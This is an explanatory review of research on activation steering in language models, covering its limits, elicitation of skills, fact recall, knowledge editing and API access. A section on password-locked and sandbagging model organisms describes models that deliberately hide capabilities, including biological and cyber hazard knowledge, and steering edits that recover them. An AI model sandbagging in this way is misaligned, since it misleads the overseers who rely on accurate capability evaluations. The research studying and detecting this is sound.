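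Voting explains less of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where voting scored 65.5% and the trained vectors scored 79.5%. Answer format also accounted for some of the gain in a test on questions about diagrams, because the steered model more often gave answers that the scoring program could read.

Vakada and colleagues also trained with the true answers, and these results look more like a ceiling. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.0% to 87.9%, while its score with the vectors stayed at about 75%. But they trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so the fully fine-tuned model may have partly memorised the answers. Comparing the two methods on the other 4,500 problems would show whether training the extra weights made the model more skilled or only helped it memorise answers.

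### Limits that come from using a fixed vector

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to imitate a "teacher" model rather than to maximise a reward. They tested five student models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on maths, science, coding and following instructions. When the teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning, one fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks. With teachers trained in other ways, performance dropped sharply and some runs collapsed.

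How differently the teacher and student behave seems to matter most. Steering vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well when the two behaved similarly, but full fine-tuning did best and vectors did worst when they behaved very differently. Cai and colleagues suggest that matching a very different teacher requires corrections that vary from input to input, which a fixed vector can't make.

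They found a similar weakness at layers near the output, where fixed vectors worked poorly even though changing the weights of the same layers worked well. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four late layers they tested, but a fixed version with the same number of trainable parameters did not.

The student's weights were the same in both versions, so this limit comes from the form of the intervention rather than the model's existing abilities. A fixed vector's failure therefore can't by itself show that the model lacks a skill.

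The contrast between training methods also appears in image generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning in a frozen version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved the model's images more than reinforcement learning on its weights had. A LoRA of the same size as the vectors recovered more of the gain from supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given examples, than they did, but no more of the gain from reinforcement learning.

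### A base model with a reasoning model as its guide

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors to change how often reasoning models backtracked or expressed uncertainty, but did not test whether the answers improved. Venhoff and colleagues later tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by steering its base model with a handful of vectors.

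The 2026 study covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning, and four by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a teacher's written reasoning. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had gone through both kinds of training. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the reasoning model on many problems and average its activations over each sentence it writes.
2. Train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their activations. The categories stand for reasoning moves such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
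3. Give the reasoning model's text to the base model and find the places where the two predict different next tokens. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's token at those places. Train another small network to choose the steering strength.
4. On new problems, run both models together. Where they agree on the next token, use it. Where they disagree, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and steer the base model with that category's vector.

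The base model writes all the text in this hybrid, sometimes under steering. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, the same 500 problems that Vakada and colleagues used.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
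| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both (QwQ-32B) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On average across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but that average appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

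Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves that its base model already has, while distillation teaches new moves. They partly acknowledge that the figure for distillation might also be low because the vectors were poorly trained or too rigid. Cai and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, because their fixed vectors also failed to imitate distant teachers.

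### Who decides when to steer?

The main objection to the hybrid is that it still runs the reasoning model at every token. That model's prediction determines whether to steer, and its activations determine which vector to use. It can therefore signal where the base model is about to go wrong, and knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that the guidance is too sparse to dictate the answers. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, using a few vectors that were the same for every problem. But even sparse steering could convey an answer. In a 500-token solution with 30 steered tokens and 15 categories, the choice of which tokens to steer and which category to use for each could carry up to about 280 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10. Nothing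 suggests that the hybrid passes on answers this way.

The control experiments are better evidence. Venhoff and colleagues changed one component at a time in two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The full hybrids closed about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| None | about 77% in both |
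| Random choice of category | 20% to 28% |
| Steering at random places | −8% and 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |

The trained vectors matter, since random ones made the base model worse. The reasoning model's guidance matters too, since random timing or random categories removed most of the gain. The experiment supports the claim that the base model can perform the individual moves, but not that it can solve the problems without help. If deciding when to make each move counts as an ability, the hybrid gets that ability from the reasoning model.

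This objection doesn't apply to the fixed vectors in the earlier experiments, because they needed no second model while the steered model was answering. The base model's own layers determined the effect of adding a constant vector, and Cai and colleagues still recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. However, training had adjusted those vectors over many attempts, so some of the skill in deciding when to make each move could have come from the training rather than the base model.

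### UNLOCK and the Master Key Hypothesis

Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to bring out reasoning in one model with directions from another, using only forward passes and no labelled answers. Their method, UNLOCK, compares two versions of a source model, such as Qwen3-4B before and after post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant). The difference between their activations on the same prompts gives a direction for each layer. UNLOCK then uses a linear map to convert the directions for a target model, adds them at every layer, and rescales the activations to their original length.

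Steering Qwen3-14B-Base this way raised its accuracy on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained version, which had gone through far more training, scored lower, at 67.8%.

That comparison uses a weak baseline. The post-trained 4B model, which helped supply the direction, scored 75.6%, and the post-trained 14B model did worse than it on all four maths benchmarks in the study. The post-trained 14B model also did worse than its own base version on one of them. The test conditions may have suited it badly. The choice of data also mattered, since the same transfer reached only 64.1% under the other of two set-ups. In the Ministral-3 family, steering raised the 8B model's score from 50.7% to 54.0% at best, while post-training raised it to 70.6%.

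Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that a capability corresponds to a direction within a small part of activation space, and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model. They think the direction can only turn on skills that the target model already learned in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

Their main evidence comes from a simpler test. They made a steering vector from the difference between prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that ask only for an answer, then used it to steer models given the answer-only prompts. If the vector brings out an existing skill, it should help the same models that asking for step-by-step reasoning helps, and it did on GSM8K.

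| Model | Answer-only prompt | Answer-only prompt with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

Neither steering nor asking for steps helped Gemma-2-2B much. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the steered models began their solutions with a narrower range of words, as if the vector concentrated the output on approaches already available to them. The word "To" had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

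This evidence fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that Gemma-2-2B lacks the skill. Its steering direction came from a larger model, so the transfer could have caused some of the failure. Balasubramanian and colleagues also admit that their categories don't explain all the results. Step-by-step reasoning, which they class as the simpler capability, was hard to transfer fully within the Gemma-2 family, while more advanced mathematical reasoning transferred within Qwen3.

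Many different steering vectors can produce much the same improvement, at least on one science benchmark. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors for that benchmark one after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones at every layer. The first set reached an accuracy of 67.5% and the eighth still reached 62.0%. However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that on maths problems, vectors at right angles to the original at two middle layers did worse.

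### Models with deliberately hidden skills

In all these experiments, nobody knows for certain which skills the model had before steering. Password-locked models, which show a known skill only when the prompt contains a password, avoid this problem. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skill back without the password.

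Steering at first seemed to do much worse. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills but that adding a steering vector failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, returned to the question with a different operation. If v is a direction of length 1, they replace the activation h with

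h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

This replaces however much of v the activation contains with a fixed amount, t. That amount is the average when the model answers honestly, for example because the prompt contains the password.

One study tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions. A steering edit recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy on new questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random edits recovered none of it.

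The earlier failures may have been partly due to weak steering rather than a limit on adding vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activation's value along v was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose quickly. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26%. Adding a small vector would presumably have failed for the same reason, but a large enough vector might have succeeded, since adding 96 would move the value from −28 to +68.

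The edit inserts the same number for every question, so it can't contain the answers. A direction found with school science questions also restored withheld knowledge about biological and cyber hazards. That knowledge must already have been in the weights, so this is strong evidence that steering can bring out a skill.

Le and colleagues also tested the original models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. Recovery was 99% and 94% in the two Mistral models, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. When the task was writing code, the edit worked in three models specialised in programming but was unreliable in a general-purpose model.

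Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied where a model has to be edited to restore a hidden skill. They hid skills in three models through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Editing a single layer restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. They explain that the early layers record that the model should answer badly, and a later layer uses this record to produce the answer. The edit must come after the record is complete, because later layers would otherwise write it again, and before the wrong answer is in place.

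The single-layer edit failed completely on a fourth kind of lock, which disrupts the activations across a band of layers. But inserting the password's stored keys and values into the attention steps restored the full skill in all three models. The locked models still had the skill, even though steering along one direction couldn't bring it out.

These tests show that steering can recover a skill the model is known to have, but can also fail to. They don't show whether steering can add a new skill, because all the models had already learned the one being tested. The locks are also artificial, and a skill that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons might not be controlled by a single direction.

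### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The results with trained vectors are harder to interpret because researchers don't know what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, vectors that reproduce its gains are bringing out latent skills. But if it adds new abilities, the vectors might be adding them too.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The base model already had a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning has only made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

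In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that when models were given many attempts at each problem (large k), base models often caught up with their trained versions and sometimes overtook them. Overtaking is possible because training can make the output less varied and remove some rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning would stall. The model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has about a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The hardest problems, where new ways of reasoning would be most useful, therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

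The same paper argues that a curriculum, which chooses and orders the training problems, can overcome this and make new problems solvable at large k. If so, the earlier results reflect a weakness of one training method rather than a limit on reinforcement learning.

The question was still open in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a continuing debate in which many studies find that reinforcement learning makes models produce solutions they could already find. It tests several explanations by intervening on one base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the difference reinforcement learning makes to "a few decisions the base model would not make". This leaves room for disagreement, because a decision that a model would not normally make could be rare or beyond its ability.

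### What would refute the ceiling?

Steering a model to write something it would never otherwise have written doesn't show that steering has brought out a new skill. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports that researchers could find a steering vector to make a large model reproduce almost any given passage nearly word for word, and even random strings of tokens, though less easily. The vector itself stores this information. A vector trained on a maths problem might likewise store its answer, so a test of new skills has to use problems that were not used to train the vector.

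Refuting the ceiling would also require independent evidence that the model lacked the skill before steering. The cleanest way to get this is to train a small model from scratch. A good candidate is the network that Petrov and colleagues trained only to sort digits in ascending order. If trained steering vectors made such a network sort new lists in descending order, with its weights unchanged, they would have added a skill, and the ceiling would not hold in general. A failure would be less informative, because vectors might still succeed in a larger network or with better training.

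For large language models, the most direct test would repeat the curriculum experiment while training only steering vectors. It would use problems whose answers are hard to guess and that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, even with worked examples and varied prompts. Researchers would then check whether the steered model could solve new problems of the same kind. Sinii and colleagues and Vakada and colleagues mainly measured single-attempt accuracy, which can't show whether steering lets a model solve problems that the base model can't.

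Even a long run of failures can't prove that a skill is absent. If a model fails a problem 3,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Defenders of the ceiling could then say that the skill had been latent but very rare. To make their claim testable, they would have to specify in advance the success rate below which a skill counts as absent.

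## Can steering supply facts or correct wrong answers?

Steering can make a model recall facts that its weights already store, and can make it more likely to answer "I don't know". It has mostly failed to turn wrong answers into right ones. Steering can add a new fact only if someone supplies it, and the result works best on one question and its paraphrases.

### Why a fact is harder than a tone

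The same push towards a cheerful tone suits replies about cooking and about trains, but correct answers differ from question to question. If a model wrongly answers no to one question and wrongly answers yes to another, a push towards yes helps with the first but reinforces the error on the second.

A steering vector can seem to correct a model's errors without doing so. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a vector that seemed to stop a model from overlooking contradictions. On logical rules that the model already handled well, the same vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction" whatever the input.

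One vector can still lead to many different answers if the model's weights supply them, as Nadaf's vector for naming capitals did. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), a similar vector made GPT-J, an early open model, name the right capital even in the middle of a sentence about a trip. Models seem to do something similar without steering. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) that when models name capitals or form past tenses, a key part of the computation amounts to adding a vector. All of this is retrieval, so it works only for facts the model learned in training.

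*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a vector can carry a fact that the weights don't contain. The facts were 12 invented details about a user, such as having a dog called Pepper. Jumle ran two Qwen3.5 models on follow-up messages with and without the fact earlier in the conversation, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding that difference at three late layers in a new conversation made the models use the fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the prompt contained it. Stronger steering mostly produced repetition. When asked for the dog's name, the larger model wrote "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vectors also didn't help the models answer yes/no questions about the facts.

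Jumle's explanation is that attention normally returns to the stated fact at each new token and retrieves what the current question requires. A stored vector is a fixed average of those effects, so anything specific to one question averages out. This leaves a push towards the word "Pepper", which became visible only in about the last sixth of the network. Broad preferences fit this account, since being vegetarian affects most food questions in the same way. Vectors for such preferences shifted the models' suggestions in the right direction, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

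Steering can even push a preference in the wrong direction. A vector built from "I can't stand jazz music" minus a baseline with no statement made the larger model more likely to recommend jazz, because the topic outweighed the negation. Subtracting the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", instead of the baseline corrected the direction of the effect. The study tested only averaged vectors on two fairly small models from one family, so it leaves open whether a trained vector could convey a fact better.

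### Personalities and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered with difference-of-means vectors built at layer 15, and prompted by telling the model to play the part. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table leaves out a fifth category, style and formatting.

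| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions but does not inject knowledge, so a Marie Curie vector changes the style of a reply without bringing up her biography. The low steering score for public figures can't be due to a lack of knowledge in the model, because the same model scored 89.1 when prompted. If the problem involves knowledge at all, it is that the vector failed to retrieve it.

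Other explanations are possible. The judge rated how much the replies resembled the person, not whether their biographical claims were accurate. Steering also roughly halved the replies' average relevance to the question, which could make an impersonation less convincing even if the model recalled the facts perfectly. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and another might work better for public figures. Steering also often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters, which takes no factual knowledge.

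Jumle's account suggests a broader reason. To imitate Marie Curie convincingly, a model must draw on different material for each question, such as physics for one and her childhood for another. A fixed vector averages this material together, whereas a prompt lets attention select what is relevant to each reply. Extraversion changes most replies in much the same way, so averaging preserves it.

### Admitting ignorance

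A fixed vector is better suited to producing "I don't know" than correct answers, because "I don't know" is the same reply whatever the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Steering the 2-billion-weight chat model along the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every question in a test on obscure entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. This direction works partly by weakening the attention heads that fetch facts about a name. Steering along the "known" direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

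Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had similar results with a confidence vector in Gemma 3 27B. They built it only from questions the model had answered correctly, so that it captured confidence rather than accuracy. Adding the vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

Neither experiment separates errors by how firmly the model holds to them. Sadeghi and Becker did so with 4,000 short factual questions from a dataset called PopQA. They allowed each model to say that it didn't know, and recorded its most likely answer plus five random samples. They then sorted the wrong answers:

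- A recoverable error is one where at least one of the samples was correct.
- An uncertain error has no correct answer among the six, and the wrong answer recurs in at most two samples.
- A confident error also has no correct answer, but the wrong answer recurs in at least four samples.

Their vector pointed from questions with a correct answer among the six to questions without one. Changes in abstention below are in percentage points.

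| Effect of steering towards "unknown" | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention on uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| *Same, with a random direction* | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Abstention on confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Abstention on correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Recoverable errors that became correct | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| *Same, with a random direction* | 6% | 6% | 9% |

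The vector mostly removed answers that the model was already unsure of. Confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones in Llama and Gemma, so many wrong answers remained. Steering also lost a modest number of correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker reduced this loss in Llama from 7 points to 2 by steering only on questions that a probe flagged as likely failures, which kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors.

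The vector rarely produced the right answer. The three models had only 71, 33 and 35 recoverable errors, so the percentages in the table correspond to about eight corrections in Llama and one in each of the others. The random direction produced about four, two and three corrections. Sadeghi and Becker attribute these changes to small pushes on nearly tied answers. But the vector was meant to increase abstention, so this was not the most favourable test of whether steering can improve recall.

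### Errors that can be read but not repaired

Better recall would be useful, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts in its benchmark but still often failed to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of those failures.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to recover such answers by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Liu focused on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and called the wrong attempts "overthinking". Missing knowledge probably did not cause these errors, since the model usually got the same questions right.

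A probe could tell overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common kind scores 66.7%. Telling overthinking from correct attempts was easier, with accuracy of up to 81.5%. Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 test questions, but none reliably improved accuracy.

The vectors changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined closely, but more changes were for the worse than for the better, and the answers drifted towards one of the options. Adding a vector that points from wrong attempts in general to correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu interprets this as a sign that the overthinking direction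 overlaps with computation the model needs for answering. The direction may instead be part of correct reasoning itself, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two other methods did better. A small trained network that computed a separate correction for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. Taking the majority vote of ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. The model could therefore produce the right answers, but a fixed vector was a poor way to select them. Liu's vectors came from average activations and probe weights, so their poor results don't contradict the gains on maths problems from vectors trained by reinforcement learning.

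The probe was still useful without steering. Liu used it to pick the 60% of test questions that the model was most likely to answer correctly, and accuracy on those was 72.3%, which is 5.5 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy.

A second medical study found a wider gap between detecting a problem from a model's activations and correcting its answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model flagged only 65 of these, yet a probe on its activations scored a hazardous case higher than a harmless one 98.2% of the time.

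Basu and colleagues built a vector by subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on hazards the model had caught. At the highest strength they tried, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5, while a random direction corrected 7. Strengthening 20 hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder corrected none of the misses.

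A fixed vector may work best when every error needs the same correction, which would explain the partial success. The missed hazards all needed the model to raise the alarm, while the medical exam questions each needed their own answer. Basu and colleagues also scored replies by looking for words such as those for emergencies, so a vector that only made the model mention emergencies more often could have produced some of the 19 corrections.

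### Knowledge editing by steering

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model's answers, for example after an election. Some editing methods use steering to make a model state facts that its weights don't contain, so they look like an exception.

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, start with about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". They record the final-layer activations on these, which lead to the old name. They then record them again after instructing the model not to mention the old name and to repeat a sentence containing the new one. From the two sets they compute a map

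h′ = Ah + b

where h is the activation on a new prompt, and the matrix A and vector b make the old set's average and pattern of variation match the new set's. A separate detector applies the map only to prompts close enough to the paraphrases.

The new fact therefore comes from the editor's prompts, and the detector determines which question it belongs to. Each edit has its own map, much like an entry in a lookup table, and A alone has over a thousand times as many numbers as a steering vector.

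Scialanga and colleagues also tested a plain difference-of-means vector for each fact, with the same detector. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the new answer on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces real facts with invented ones.

| Method | GPT2-XL, original wording | GPT2-XL, paraphrases | Llama 2 7B, original wording | Llama 2 7B, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
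| One vector per fact | 85 | 35 | 91 | 41 |
| SAKE | 97 | 85 | 98 | 82 |

A vector can thus make a model give a new answer to a prompt with known wording, but it often fails when the wording changes. This result is much better than Jumle's, probably because the task is easier. The prompts in this test stop just where the new name should come, so the vector only has to push the model towards one word. Jumle's models had to fit the fact into a whole reply, with the vector applied at every token.

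Even with SAKE, models have more trouble using the new fact in further reasoning. For example, a model that has learned of a new president should also give a new answer about the president's son. On two kinds of question that combine facts like this, SAKE scored between 28% and 50%, although Scialanga and colleagues had included examples of such implications when building the maps. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) steered many middle and late layers instead of only the last. In a test of 120 edits, made one at a time in the same two models, they reached 91% to 93% on paraphrases but only 7% to 45% on questions that combine facts.

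A more practical approach is to keep the fact in text and use steering to control whether the model relies on it. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) put the updated fact in a note in the prompt. One vector makes the model use the note when it is relevant to the question, and another makes the model keep its own answer when it isn't. In Qwen3-8B, the full method, which also edits some weights, cut the rate at which the model applied a note to the wrong person or thing from 39.2% to 7.5%. Without the note, the steered model answered 1.7% of the questions correctly, the same as the unsteered model. Zhao and colleagues trained the vectors only to control the use of the note, so this result confirms that the fact was stored in the note but doesn't test whether a vector could have stored it.

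## Why can't an API customer steer a closed model?

An API customer can't steer a closed model because the provider runs it on its own computers and returns little more than the finished text. Those computers produce the activations during every request, so the provider could let customers read or change them without releasing the weights, but the main commercial APIs don't offer this.

### One request, from prompt to reply

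Suppose a company hosts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a customer sends it a 100-token prompt. The server computes the prompt's activations in the memory of its graphics processors, then generates the reply one token at a time. Anyone who wants to steer the model has to change the activations between two layers during this process.

At two bytes per number, one activation takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a 100-token prompt and a 100-token reply together produce more than 50 megabytes of activations. The customer receives only the reply, which is about 400 bytes, and the server discards most of the activations almost immediately.

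Some of the internal state lasts longer. Servers usually keep the keys and values each layer computes, because later tokens need them, and a provider can reuse them when another request starts with the same text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input to that model costs $10 per million tokens, or $1 if the provider has already cached it. Customers can benefit from this stored state by sending the same text again, but they can't read or change it.

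### Levels of access

The person steering a model needs access to its activations but doesn't have to hold its weights, as long as whoever runs the model does. Papers on steering often describe it as needing the weights. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, for example, lists "full access to the model's weights" among the requirements.

| Access | What the customer can do | Build a vector? | Apply a vector? |
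|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Send prompts and read replies | No | No |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model found certain tokens | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Have the provider train a private copy on chosen examples | No | No |
| Reading activations | Record the model's state at a chosen layer | Yes | No |
| Writing activations | Change the model's state at a chosen layer | Only by trial and error | Yes |
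| Full weights | Run and alter the model on any suitable hardware | Yes | Yes |

Someone with the full weights has every other kind of access too, but the other rows don't always include the rights in the rows above them. A fine-tuning customer can change a model more deeply than steering would, for instance, but learns nothing about its activations. A fine-tuning service could in principle train a steering vector, since a vector is just a bias, but the provider decides which numbers the training adjusts. (Whether any of the first three kinds of access can imitate steering is a separate question.)

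The table assumes the difference-of-means recipe. Vectors trained on a task, such as those that improved maths scores, also require gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the vector would affect the result. A customer with writing access alone could only try vectors and compare the replies, which would be slow because each vector has thousands of numbers to set.

### What the main providers offer

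OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists the extra data that a customer can request with a reply, and the list does not include activations. Most of the data comes from tools such as web search. Only the log probabilities of the output tokens and the model's encrypted reasoning come from the language model's own computation. A customer can store the encrypted reasoning and send it back in a later turn but can't read it.

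According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request token probabilities only if they turn reasoning off. OpenAI's stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't allow that, so neither returns probabilities. The guide also advertises "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model more text instructions while it works.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning either, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform for older models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A GPT-6 Astra customer therefore has only the access listed in the first row of the table.

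Anthropic lets customers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this service ignores logit_bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and any request for token probabilities.

Amazon's Bedrock platform offers fine-tuning for some Claude models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service for what was then Anthropic's most compact model. After OpenAI's announcement in May 2026, the software company Tessl reported that business customers could still fine-tune Claude on Bedrock and Google's Gemini on Vertex AI. These models run on the provider's servers whether or not they are fine-tuned, and fine-tuning a model does not let the customer see its activations.

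### Services that have hosted steering

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, lets people steer a model without holding its weights. NDIF's *Get Started* describes it as a free service that hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change their internals. The hosted models include versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists Llama-3.1-405B, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a laptop can hold.

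Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a Python package. They write a short program that specifies a model, a prompt, a layer and what to save or change there. NNsight turns the program into a graph of operations and sends it to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns the saved results. A researcher could steer a model with two such programs, one to save its activations on the example texts and another to add the vector computed from them while the model answers a new prompt.

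*NDIF resilient ecosystem* calls this arrangement "structured access", in which researchers probe and customise a model "without taking custody of the weights". A company could offer the same for a closed model, but it would first have to remove some functions. According to *NNsight and NDIF*, NNsight gives access to a model's parameters as well as its activations and gradients. This is harmless for open models, because anyone can download their parameters.

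Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried a commercial version called Ember, which it introduced as the first hosted API of its kind. The models it offered included Llama 3.3 70B. Customers searched for features, adjusted them and saved the result as a variant of the model, as Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains. They did not supply their own vectors. One feature controlled how concise the replies were, and average reply length varied with the feature's strength.

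Ember's steering service no longer exists. Goodfire deprecated the demonstration and the API, according to a notice added to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* in February 2026, which gives no reason. The company's current product, Silico, is a platform for training and debugging models, and *Build AI models the way you write software* offers access to it by request. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, has also let visitors steer some of them in a browser.

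The best-known example of steering a closed model is Golden Gate Claude. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, and users could not change either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) notes that the company has also steered Claude 4.5 in its own safety tests. Anthropic can evidently steer its closed models but has chosen not to let customers do so.

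### What activations would reveal

Fear of giving away details of the model is one likely reason to withhold activations, and even token probabilities reveal more than they seem to. A model computes the score of every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activation h by a matrix W:

scores = W · h

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has four words. The customer sees the scores but not the activations.

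| Hidden activation | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

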